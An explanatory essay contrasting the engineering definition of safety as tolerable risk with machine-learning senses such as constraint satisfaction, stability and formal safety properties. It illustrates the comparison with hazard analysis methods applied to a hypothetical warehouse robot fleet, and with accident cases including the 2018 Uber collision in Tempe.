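# What "Safe" Means in Machine Learning and in Safety Engineering

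## The two meanings of "safe" and the terms needed to compare them

"Safe" has different technical meanings in safety engineering and machine learning. Safety engineers call a machine safe when the risk of harm it poses where people use it is low enough for society to tolerate. Machine-learning researchers usually call a learned controller safe when its behaviour stays within a mathematically defined limit. For example, the limit may require that the machine does not topple, or that it enters a forbidden area no more often than the designer allows. Both fields now produce evidence about the same robots, drones and cars.

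The difference matters in practice to an assessor, the person who judges whether a machine may go into service. Suppose a supplier offers a warehouse a mobile robot controlled by a neural network, and the brochure calls the controller "provably safe". The assessor has to decide whether people may work beside the robot, but the proof, even if correct, may concern something else, such as whether the robot returns to its planned path after a bump. The assessor therefore has to find out what the proof limits and what it assumes, and then work out how that limit relates to people getting hurt.

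The comparison uses a hypothetical warehouse fleet with invented figures. The fleet has 50 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, for a total of 200,000 robot-hours. Each robot completes 20 three-minute missions an hour, so the fleet completes 4 million missions a year. Each robot's controller chooses an action 10 times a second, which is 1,800 decisions a mission and 36,000 an hour. The whole fleet makes 7.2 billion decisions a year. A person is in the robot's path on 1 mission in 100, which means 40,000 encounters a year, or one every five hours for each robot. A guarantee can apply per decision, per mission or per hour, and the same small probability of failure implies a very different number of failures a year in each case.

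### From hazard to tolerable risk

*Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, gives committees that draft international standards a common vocabulary for harm and risk. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the guide and confirmed it as current on 14 July 2025. A supplement, IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026), covers work alongside autonomous machines and names machine learning among the technologies that drafters should consider. It keeps Guide 51 as a binding reference and has the same goal, tolerable risk.

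Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property, or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a loaded robot moving through the warehouse. A hazardous situation arises when people are exposed to the hazard, for instance when a picker stands in the aisle. A hazardous event is one that can cause harm, such as the robot failing to brake, and the resulting harm might be a broken leg. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) analyzes robots controlled by a language model using a shorter version of this chain from the machinery standard ISO 12100.

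Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability includes people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the fleet, exposure is the 1 mission in 100. Whether a hazardous event occurs depends on the neural network, the brakes, the scanner and the state of the floor. Avoidance depends on whether the picker hears the robot coming and has room to step aside. A theorem about the network therefore concerns only one of the things that determine whether a hazardous event occurs, and it doesn't address exposure or avoidance.

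ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where tolerable risk is the level of risk that a society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. This level is above zero, because the guide assumes that every product contains hazards and leaves some residual risk after the designer has taken measures to reduce it. Those who set the level may weigh the ideal of absolute safety against what is achievable, and may consider cost and fitness for purpose. They also need to review the level when technology makes improvements affordable. The assessment covers the product's whole life and includes foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. For example, if pickers learn that a robot always stops for them, some will step in front of one to cross the aisle sooner, and under Guide 51 the designer should have anticipated this.

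Other standards word the definition differently. IEC 61508, on the functional safety of electronic control systems, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", and the road-vehicle standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 define it as "absence of unreasonable risk". *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026) treats these definitions as equivalent in intent but prefers "tolerable", because "acceptable" could be taken to mean that the public has accepted a technology. Guide 51 uses "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms.

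All of these definitions are relative, in that something counts as safe if its risk is low enough. The public, however, often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, which no product can be. ISO/IEC therefore advises drafters to avoid "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives where they add no information, and to name the objective instead. A "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet", and a "safe floor-covering" becomes a "slip resistant floor-covering". Confusing the absolute and relative senses also causes legal problems. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), regulation that assumes an absolute notion of safety leaves developers of automated vehicles in legal uncertainty, since they have to balance safety against mobility, and at worst it keeps the technology off the road.

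The advice works well on the supplier's brochure. If the assessor strikes out "provably safe controller" and asks for the objective, the supplier might write "a controller with a proof that the robot moves at no more than 0.3 metres per second while its scanner reports a person within two metres". This wording is much better because the assessor can see that the proof covers only people the scanner reports, and can ask how often the scanner misses someone.

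*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) reports the view of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, that safety emerges from a whole system and never belongs to a single component. On this view, no controller is safe or unsafe by itself, because the same controller could run a light cart in an empty hall or a forklift on a crowded ramp.

### What a learned controller does, and how researchers limit it

A common way to train such a controller is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard vocabulary. At each step the learner, or agent, observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that grades the result. For a warehouse robot the state would include its position, speed and load and the whereabouts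 of people nearby. The action is a speed and steering command. The reward might be a point for each delivery, less a little for every second it took. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the controller chooses an action from what it observes, and training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected total reward:

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

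Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula includes harm only if the designer puts it into the reward. If only deliveries earn reward, a policy that occasionally clips someone's heel but saves ten seconds per mission scores higher than one that waits.

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez call the term "safe reinforcement learning" heavily overloaded. They find four senses in the literature: consistent performance, keeping to constraints, having the right objective (the concern of work on AI alignment), and accepting human intervention. Their headings for these senses don't mention injury. For robots, the evidence of safety is usually narrower still. A table in the survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) lists, under "Safety Properties", whether each method handles constraints and whether it guarantees stability.

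In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) defined safety as stability, which is roughly the ability to recover. They worked with the region of attraction, a set of states in which a machine that starts inside never leaves and eventually reaches its goal. Their example is a car that can always get back to a reasonable speed in the middle of the lane. They proved that, with high probability, an algorithm can enlarge its estimate of this region by experiment without ever leaving the region. In simulation, they trained a network to balance an inverted pendulum without it ever falling. The proof uses Lyapunov stability, a concept from control theory, and requires dynamics without sudden jumps, a statistical model with reliable error bars, and a first policy that already works near the goal.

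With the same guarantee, the warehouse robot always returns to its planned path. If the model behind the proof leaves people out, the robot still counts as stable when a picker is standing on that path, even though it could hit them.

Most other work uses a constraint, a limit on states, actions or accumulated cost that the policy must respect while it maximises reward. One kind keeps the machine within a permitted set of states. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

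$$\mathbb{P}\big(s_t \in \mathcal{C} \text{ for every } t = 0,\dots,T\big) \ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\mathcal{C}$ is the permitted set, and $\delta$ is the largest allowed probability of leaving it during one episode of $T+1$ steps. For a walking Unitree G1 humanoid, their set requires the robot's base to stay at least 0.67 metres up, with roll within 0.35 radians and pitch within 0.5, and the centre of pressure to stay inside the area that the feet span. In simulated ten-second episodes their method broke these limits far less often than a standard training algorithm did, for comparable reward. Policies trained in this way also ran on the real robot and on a small drone without further training. The researchers are frank that the experiments do not meet some of the theorem's assumptions, among them the number of trial runs it requires, although the robots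 also did better than the rather loose theoretical bounds.

These limits describe a robot that stays upright, which is useful because a falling humanoid is a hazard. But $\mathcal{C}$ does not account for whether anyone is close enough to be hit.

The word "permitted" is also ambiguous. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states in which the limits hold now from states in which they hold now and will continue to hold under the policy. A robot that is half a metre from a picker and moving towards them at two metres per second is in the first group but not the second, because it has not touched anyone yet but cannot stop in time. The second group is the one worth proving something about. It is an invariant set, which means that once the system is inside it, the system never leaves under that policy.

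The other common kind of constraint is a budget. The designer attaches a cost $c_t$ to each step, perhaps 1 whenever the robot comes within half a metre of a person and 0 otherwise, and requires the expected total to stay below a threshold $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \ \le\ d$$

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) calls this the usual form. In the standard problem, the cost and $d$ are both given; that paper treats the less usual case in which the algorithm has to learn them. The mathematics is the same whatever the cost represents. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez illustrate a cumulative constraint with an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. An algorithm that satisfies this constraint is doing safe reinforcement learning by the field's definition, even though nobody is in danger.

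Stability theorems and proofs about constraints are both behavioural guarantees, meaning mathematical statements that a system's behaviour stays within a stated limit, with certainty or with a stated probability, if stated assumptions hold. Distinguishing these guarantees from claims about harm is useful because a robot can violate a constraint without hurting anyone, or hurt someone without violating a constraint. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes this distinction. It uses "constraint" for the specification of a requirement and "violation" for a failure to meet it, and treats hazard and risk as separate terms.

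Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the AI sense of "safe" may directly contradict the older one. Safety engineers look for the harm a system can do while it meets its specification, whereas much AI work counts meeting the specification as safety. Suppose a warehouse robot must never come within half a metre of a person. It sees a picker late, brakes hard and stops 60 centimetres away, which satisfies the constraint, but the top crate slides off onto the picker's foot.

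Machine learning papers can also misdescribe safety engineering. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) presents the shaping of loss functions (the quantities that training reduces) as a representative approach of safety engineering. An engineer who works from Guide 51 would hardly recognise this description, and would want to know who could get hurt before adjusting anything. The paper's aim, a proven upper bound on a system's residual risk, is much closer to what the engineer needs.

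### Safety and liveness in formal methods

A further sense of "safe" comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. Assessors meet it when a neural network is verified against a specification. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties one may want to prove about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In Lamport's example, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. The safety property is that the first never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one, which involves no danger to anyone. In a later comment on the paper, Lamport recalls having stolen the terms from Petri nets, a notation for processes that run side by side; they did not come from safety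 engineering.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states $\sigma$, and a property $P$ as a set of such runs. $P$ is a safety property if every run outside it goes wrong at some identifiable point, beyond repair:

$$\sigma \notin P \ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

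where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run and $\beta$ is any continuation. The definition asks nothing else of the "bad thing", so serving customers out of turn qualifies. A liveness property is the reverse: however a run has gone so far, some continuation still satisfies it. Termination is one example, and the eventual answering of every request is another. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of one safety property and one liveness property, so a complete specification generally needs both kinds.

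"The robot eventually stops when a person steps out" is a liveness property. It is useless to the person, because no finite wait can show that it is false. "The robot stops within half a second" is a safety property, because after half a second anyone can see whether it failed. The programming newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, so a fleet that never left its chargers would pass any list of them that supplier and assessor agreed on. In the engineering sense, a robot that does not move can still be unsafe, for example if it has stopped across a fire exit.

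### An early attempt to join the fields

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, tried to give machine learning a definition of safety that engineers could share, and Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) developed it further in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*. The definition, taken from the philosophers of risk Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson, is the minimisation of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about unwanted outcomes that are severe enough to count as harmful. Risk is the expected harm, which one can calculate when the probabilities are known. When they are not known, the uncertainty is epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge that someone could in principle obtain. Because the definition covers only severe outcomes, a badly chosen news story on a web portal is an error but not a safety issue.

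Their target was the standard recipe of machine learning, which is to choose the function $h$ with the smallest average loss on $m$ training examples,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(h(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $L$ measures the gap between the prediction $h(x_i)$ and the true answer $y_i$. Statisticians call this average the "empirical risk", a use of the word that has nothing to do with injury. Varshney and Alemzadeh give several reasons why a small average is not enough. The training examples may come from different conditions than those in use. Even if they do not, rare conditions may be missing from them, and there the function's output reflects the designer's modelling choices more than any evidence. An average also promises little to the handful of people on whom a system makes only a few predictions. And $L$ measures prediction error, where an engineer would want the cost to a human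 being.

One of their cases is a fatal collision between a car in autopilot mode and a truck, the first known death in over 130 million miles. The truck was unusually high and white, against a bright sky, and the car did not brake. The system had a very good average safety record but could not handle this condition. Another case is surgical robots, whose training data often consist of elementary suturing gestures by well-trained surgeons and may not represent a real operation.

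Varshney also adapted four safety strategies from engineering to machine learning. The first is to remove the hazard, as airship builders do when they give up hydrogen. The machine learning counterpart is to use a model simple enough for people to understand it and remove spurious patterns. The second is to keep a safety reserve by training the model against the worst plausible conditions. The third is to make the system fail harmlessly by letting the model decline to answer and pass the case to a person. The fourth is to use procedures such as audits and staff training. How well the third strategy works depends on the setting. A doctor has time to review a case that the model declines, but the warehouse controller decides every tenth of a second, which is too fast for a person to take over. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge that only something like a dead man's switch is left for systems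 that act within milliseconds, and the same is true at the controller's speed.

The definition is a useful bridge between the fields, mainly because it makes human harm the thing to reduce and counts ignorance as part of the problem. But an assessor following Guide 51 needs to know whether risk has been reduced to a tolerable level, and one can minimise risk for years without reaching that level. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that society sets the acceptable level unevenly, tolerating hundreds of thousands of deaths a year on the roads but only tens in commercial aircraft. Their definition does not include such a level, however, and epistemic uncertainty has no agreed unit in which to set one. The proposal also did not settle usage, and it is not among the definitions of safe reinforcement learning that Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez collected eight years later.

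An assessor who meets the word "safe" in a supplier's evidence can place it with five questions.

| Sense of "safe" | What does it bound? | Over what system? | Under which assumptions? | In what unit? | Who sets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | Risk of harm | The whole product in its place of use, with foreseeable misuse | The analysts found the hazards and estimated the risks well | Probability of harm at each severity, for example serious injuries a year | Society, through standards and law |
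| Stability | Where the machine can go and where it ends up | The policy and a model of the machine | Smooth dynamics, honest error bars, a workable first policy | A region of starting states, with a probability | The designer, within what physics allows |
| Permitted states | Probability of leaving a set of states | The policy in its training environment | Real conditions resemble training; enough trial runs | Probability per episode | The designer |
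| Cost budget | Expected total cost | The policy in its training environment | As for permitted states; the cost tracks something that matters | Whatever the cost counts, per episode | Whoever states the problem |
| Formal safety property | Whether a specified event ever happens | A program, or a model of one | The model matches the real thing | Yes or no | Whoever writes the specification |
| Varshney's definition | Expected harm, and ignorance about it | A learned model and the people around it | Someone can put a cost on outcomes | Human cost; no agreed unit for ignorance | Society decides what counts as harm; the definition has no stopping point |

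## Finding the hazards of the whole system

A behavioural guarantee can limit only what somebody thought to specify. Before reading any proof, the assessor therefore needs a list of the ways the warehouse fleet could hurt people, and engineers have several systematic methods for making one. Most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old, as Leveson (2026) notes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. Their inventors did not have neural networks in mind, so the assessor should also ask how well each method works when one part of the system is a learned policy.

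### HAZOP: departures from intended behaviour

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, comes from the chemical industry. For the fleet, the study team might include the robot's designer, a brake engineer, the shift manager and a picker. The team divides the system into pieces small enough to discuss and writes down what each piece should do. It then applies a fixed list of guide words to each of these intentions to find ways the piece could depart from it. For every believable departure, the team records possible causes, consequences, existing protection and any further action.

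Suppose the intention is that the robot slows to 0.3 metres per second when a person is within two metres. With the guide word "no", the robot doesn't slow at all, and with "less" it slows only to 0.8. With "more", it brakes so hard that its top crate slides off. With "late", it doesn't start to slow until it is half a metre from the picker. With "part of", it might respond to one picker but ignore a second who steps out from behind a rack. With "other than", it might stop for a strip of loose packing film, causing the robot behind to run into it.

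The guide words apply to behaviour, so the team can do all this without knowing how the network works. Finding causes is harder. A valve can stick, corrode or receive the wrong signal, and each cause has its own remedy. For a network that brakes late, the team may end up writing "case missing from the training data" in every row, which could well be true but is little help to the designer.

HAZOP is also weaker when the design intention is wrong. If a heavily loaded robot needs three metres to slow down on a wet floor, it can hit a picker while doing exactly what the team wrote down. The timing of the analysis matters too. Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) observes that chemical companies often analyse hazards late in design or on existing plants, when the only affordable remedy is to add protective devices.

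### Failure modes and effects analysis: from part to effect

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a parts list. For each part, analysts write down how it can fail, how the failure would affect the parts around it and the whole robot, and how someone would notice it. For example, worn brake pads lengthen the stopping distance, so the robot may reach a picker before it stops. A monthly brake test would reveal the wear. Dust on the scanner window shortens the scanner's range, so the robot detects people late. A fixed reflector beside the charger would let staff check the range every night. If the radio link drops, the robot stops where it is, which is harmless unless it is blocking a fire exit.

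FMEA handles wear and breakage well, and it gives the maintenance staff something to do about each line. The line for the policy is harder to fill in. FMEA works well for the computer that runs the network, which can overheat or freeze. But the network itself doesn't wear out, and nobody has a catalogue of its failure modes like the one a brake manufacturer can supply for brakes. Analysts can list wrong outputs, such as "does not brake" and "brakes late", but then they are doing a HAZOP.

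In a basic FMEA, engineers also consider only one failure at a time. The robot might still stop in time with either a dusty scanner or worn brakes, but not with both.

### Fault tree analysis: from accident to causes

Fault trees can represent such combinations. According to Leveson, engineers first developed them for complex weapons programmes such as the Minuteman missile. The analyst puts the accident at the top and asks what could cause it, then asks the same about each cause. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

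Suppose the warehouse robot has a separate cut-off, with its own laser scanner, that stops the robot when something comes too close. A small tree, with invented probabilities, looks like this:

```
Robot hits a person on a mission
└─ AND
   ├─ A person is in the path: 0.01
   └─ The robot does not stop in time
      └─ OR
         ├─ The brakes fail when commanded: 0.00001
         └─ No stop command reaches the brakes
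            └─ AND
               ├─ The policy does not command a stop: 0.001
               └─ The cut-off does not trip: 0.001
```

If the events are independent, the analyst multiplies probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, small probabilities can simply be added:

$$P(\text{no stop command}) = 0.001 \times 0.001 = 10^{-6}$$

$$P(\text{robot does not stop}) \approx 10^{-5} + 10^{-6} = 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

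$$P(\text{hit}) = 0.01 \times 1.1 \times 10^{-5} = 1.1 \times 10^{-7}\ \text{per mission}$$

Over 4 million missions a year this comes to 0.44 collisions, or roughly one every two years and three months.

The result depends heavily on the policy and the cut-off failing independently. Both use laser scanners, and black trousers reflect little laser light. Suppose that, for this and similar reasons, the cut-off also fails in one out of ten cases where the policy fails. The probability that no stop command reaches the brakes rises from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, and the fleet now has 4.4 collisions a year, ten times as many, although no part has become less reliable on average. Leveson describes the same problem in nuclear power, where engineers treated protective barriers as independent because they worked on different physical principles. Replacing the physical devices with software undermined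 that assumption. Two networks trained on the same recordings may be a particularly bad case, since they could easily fail in the same situations.

The figure of 0.001 for the policy is also questionable. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in *STPA Handbook* that such calculations require failures to be random, and that software and people do not fail randomly. A network that misses black trousers has a systematic failure, one that comes from a flaw in specification or design and recurs whenever the triggering conditions do.

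Even if the network's response to each condition is fixed, the conditions themselves seem to arise more or less at random. The number therefore describes only the mix of encounters in one warehouse, and it would no longer be accurate if, for example, management issued everyone with black trousers. The tree also contains only what the analyst put in it, and its single entry for the policy covers every reason why the network might not brake.

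### STPA: unsafe control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as a control problem. Its premise is that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between working parts as well as from broken parts. Leveson and Thomas divide the analysis into four steps.

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, unlike in Guide 51, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. A loss can be anything the stakeholders find unacceptable, including a failed mission or a damaged reputation, so an STPA hazard may not endanger anyone. For the fleet, one loss is injury to a person, and a hazard that leads to it is "a robot does not keep the minimum distance from people". Other hazards are "a robot blocks an escape route" and "a load leaves the robot in transit". Hazards describe the whole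 system, so "brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself. Analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint on the system, such as "robots must keep the minimum distance from people".

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows what each person or component controls and what feedback comes back. In the warehouse, site managers set speed limits and staffing levels. A floor supervisor can halt robots and receives their alarms. Dispatch software assigns missions, the policy commands speed and steering, and the motors and brakes move the robot. Scanners and wheel sensors send readings back to the policy. Each controller needs a process model, a picture of the state of whatever it controls, and the analysts check that it gets enough feedback to keep this picture accurate. For example, if nobody tells the supervisor that a robot's scanner is dirty,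 the supervisor has no reason to halt the robot.

In the third step, analysts take each command and look for the situations in which it would be unsafe. There are four ways this can happen, here applied to the policy's brake command:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example for the fleet |
|---|---|
| Not providing the command | The policy does not brake when a person is in the robot's path |
| Providing the command | The policy brakes at full force while the robot carries a tall, loose load |
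| Wrong timing or order | The policy brakes when the robot is already too close to stop |
| Wrong duration | The policy releases the brakes while the person is still crossing |

Each entry has to state the situation, because whether braking is safe depends on it. Analysts keep an entry even if a backup exists, since the method considers the worst case and the backup might not work. They would therefore keep the first entry in the table despite the cut-off, though they might drop it if they were considering what is likely.

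In the last step, analysts look for the causal scenarios behind each entry. A controller may fail to brake because its hardware breaks, its control algorithm is flawed, another controller gives it an unsafe command, or its process model is wrong. It may also give the right brake command but to no effect, for example on a wet floor. With ordinary software, analysts can read the algorithm and inspect the variables that represent the outside world. In a neural network, the algorithm and the representation of the world are both spread across the weights, so analysts usually can't say why it would do the wrong thing.

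They can still check whether the policy receives the information it needs. Without a measurement of the load's weight, or data from which to infer it, the policy can't determine how early to brake. Finding such a gap before training is valuable, and a HAZOP or a parts list might not reveal it.

Finding scenarios depends a good deal on the analyst. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for this step, partly because newcomers get stuck on it and reviewers need a way to spot gaps.

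Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the others did, plus many more, at much lower cost. But they developed STPA themselves, and they refer readers to presentations at their own workshops. STPA also doesn't estimate probabilities. An assessor can use it to find out how a picker might get hurt, but needs other evidence to judge how often that will happen, and so whether the risk is tolerable.

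### Reliability and safety are different properties

STPA is based on Leveson's argument in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that safety and reliability are different properties. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time under given conditions. The book defines safety as the absence of accidents with unacceptable losses, and concludes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

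The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows why checking each component separately isn't enough. When the spacecraft deployed its landing legs, the leg sensors produced spurious signals, as expected. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. The legs and the software both worked to specification, but the designers had not accounted for how they would interact.

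In the white paper, Leveson describes a similar accident at a chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. Catalyst had just entered the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. It sounded the alarm and left the water at a low flow, as instructed. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. According to Leveson, if the engineers had known of this scenario, they would have changed the design to open the water valve before the catalyst valve, without bothering to calculate the scenario's probability.

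This argument applies to behavioural guarantees. A proof that a policy always respects its constraint is about the strongest evidence of reliability one could have, but the lander's software also met its specification. The proof doesn't establish whether the constraint is the right one, or what happens when the policy interacts with everything else in the warehouse, even if every part behaves correctly.

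Reliability isn't always necessary for safety either, since a system can be safe with unreliable parts if their failures do no harm. A warehouse robot that stops for shadows twenty times an hour delivers goods poorly, but it may be quite safe for the pickers. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of operators who prevent accidents by ignoring a procedure that doesn't fit the situation. Sometimes reliability and safety conflict. A stronger pressure tank ruptures less often, but at a higher pressure, which can do more damage.

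Parts do break, and the risk depends on how often. In the original fault tree, brake failures account for 0.4 of the 0.44 collisions a year. Halving the brakes' failure probability would prevent 0.2 collisions a year, while halving the policy's would prevent only 0.02. A team that studied interactions and never asked the manufacturer how often the brakes fail would miss most of the risk. A better design could help, such as brakes with springs that close them when the power fails, but springs and pads also wear out, so the assessor would still need a failure rate.

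Leveson accepts much of this. The white paper agrees that reliability and safety overlap, and says that aircraft makers successfully assign a reliability target to each component, partly because their designs change slowly. *Engineering a Safer World* accepts that preventing failures works well in a simple case involving only physical failures, but also calls FMEA "not appropriate for safety analysis". That goes too far if it means an assessor can do without FMEA, because somebody has to work out what happens when a brake wears out. Leveson's 2026 article is more moderate, describing the older tools' assumptions about what causes accidents as "no longer complete". A fleet with mechanical brakes and a learned policy needs both kinds of analysis.

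### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. An operator sat at the wheel to monitor it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

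| Seconds before impact | System's label for the woman | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between next lane and static | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
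| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The system detected her in plenty of time, and it reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. But each time it changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated her as a new object, often a stationary one, although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design made no provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

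Uber knew that pedestrians crossed mid-block. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had met such pedestrians, and their training included jaywalkers. The company had identified the hazard for its operators but had not designed the software to deal with it.

The car hit her at 39 mph after a deliberate delay in braking. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed, the system waited one second to check for a false alarm or let the operator take over. If it still couldn't avoid the collision within those limits, it would not brake hard merely to reduce the impact. The limits also didn't suit the time available, because at 5 metres per second cubed a car takes 1.4 seconds to build up to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained when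 the system detected the emergency.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so those results are probably optimistic. But when a British test centre re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

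The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. It also cited research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as failures become rarer. The system did not alert the operator when it began to suppress braking, even though it depended on her most at that moment.

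About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. It had no safety division, no formal safety plan, and no dedicated safety manager.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and the company's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. *Engineering a Safer World*, published years before the crash, argues that such distinctions between causes have no objective basis, and that investigators often stop at the operator because it is hard to trace causes back through a person. The NTSB looked beyond the operator, and most of its recommendations concern oversight by companies and governments. But someone who read only the probable cause might conclude that Uber just needed a more attentive operator.

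### What a guarantee on one component could have caught

A common guarantee for a classifier is that small changes in its input won't change the label. This might have stopped the labels from switching back and forth, but a steady label could have been just as bad. When the system consistently labelled the woman a vehicle or a bicycle, it mostly predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

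The discarded positions are a better case for formal proof. Engineers could require that a change of label never erases an object's past positions, and check the software against that requirement. Uber's system would have failed this check, but it would have passed a check against its own design, which included discarding the positions. The proof is only useful here if somebody has first realised that the lost positions matter, for example by asking in an STPA what the path predictor needs to know about a person crossing the road.

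A proof that Uber's car never exceeded its braking limits would have held throughout the crash. A requirement to brake as hard as possible whenever a collision was imminent would have exposed the one-second delay immediately, but Uber had chosen that delay to avoid needless violent manoeuvres. The engineers would then have had to decide how many false alarms they could accept and who would protect pedestrians during that second. Uber relied on the operator for that protection, so any guarantee about the car as a whole would have had to assume that the operator was watching.

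A guarantee on Uber's software would not have covered the disabled Volvo brakes. A separate, correct proof that Volvo's system worked would not have helped either, because the system was off. An analyst who drew the control structure would have had a good chance of noticing the problem, since the diagram would show two controllers for the same brakes and a rule that disconnected one of them.

No proof about a component could have shown that the operator would stay attentive, or that the company would review its recordings and keep a second person in the car. The warehouse's floor supervisor is a similar weak point. If the supplier's argument relies on the supervisor to halt a robot when an alarm sounds, the assessor needs to know how many alarms the supervisor gets in a shift, how quickly the supervisor responds, and who checks those responses.

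## Estimating the risk and setting the target

After listing the hazards, analysts still need to know how often someone will get hurt and when the designer has done enough. They therefore estimate the risk of each hazard, compare it with the tolerable level, and use the difference to set a requirement for the machine. The risk estimate depends on how severe the harm could be, how often people encounter the hazard, and how likely they are to avoid harm.

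### The fleet's target

Take the hazard that a robot fails to keep its distance from people. Suppose the warehouse's owner, its staff and the regulator settle on a limit of 1 serious injury per 10 million robot-hours. Severity is already part of this figure, because it counts only serious injuries. Bruises would need a separate, looser limit. Each robot meets a person once every five hours, so exposure is 0.2 encounters an hour. For avoidance, suppose that a breach of the separation distance seriously injures someone 1 time in 10, and that otherwise the person steps aside or gets away with a bruise. If $p$ is the probability of a breach in one encounter, then

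$$0.2 \times p \times 0.1 \ \le\ 10^{-7} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \ \le\ 5\times 10^{-6}$$

The robots may therefore breach the distance in 1 encounter out of 200,000. Over the fleet's 40,000 encounters a year, different breach probabilities have these results:

| Breach probability per encounter | Breaches a year | Serious injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 ("99% safe") | 400 | 40 |
| 0.001 | 40 | 4 |
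| 0.0001 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.000005 (the target) | 0.2 | 0.02 |

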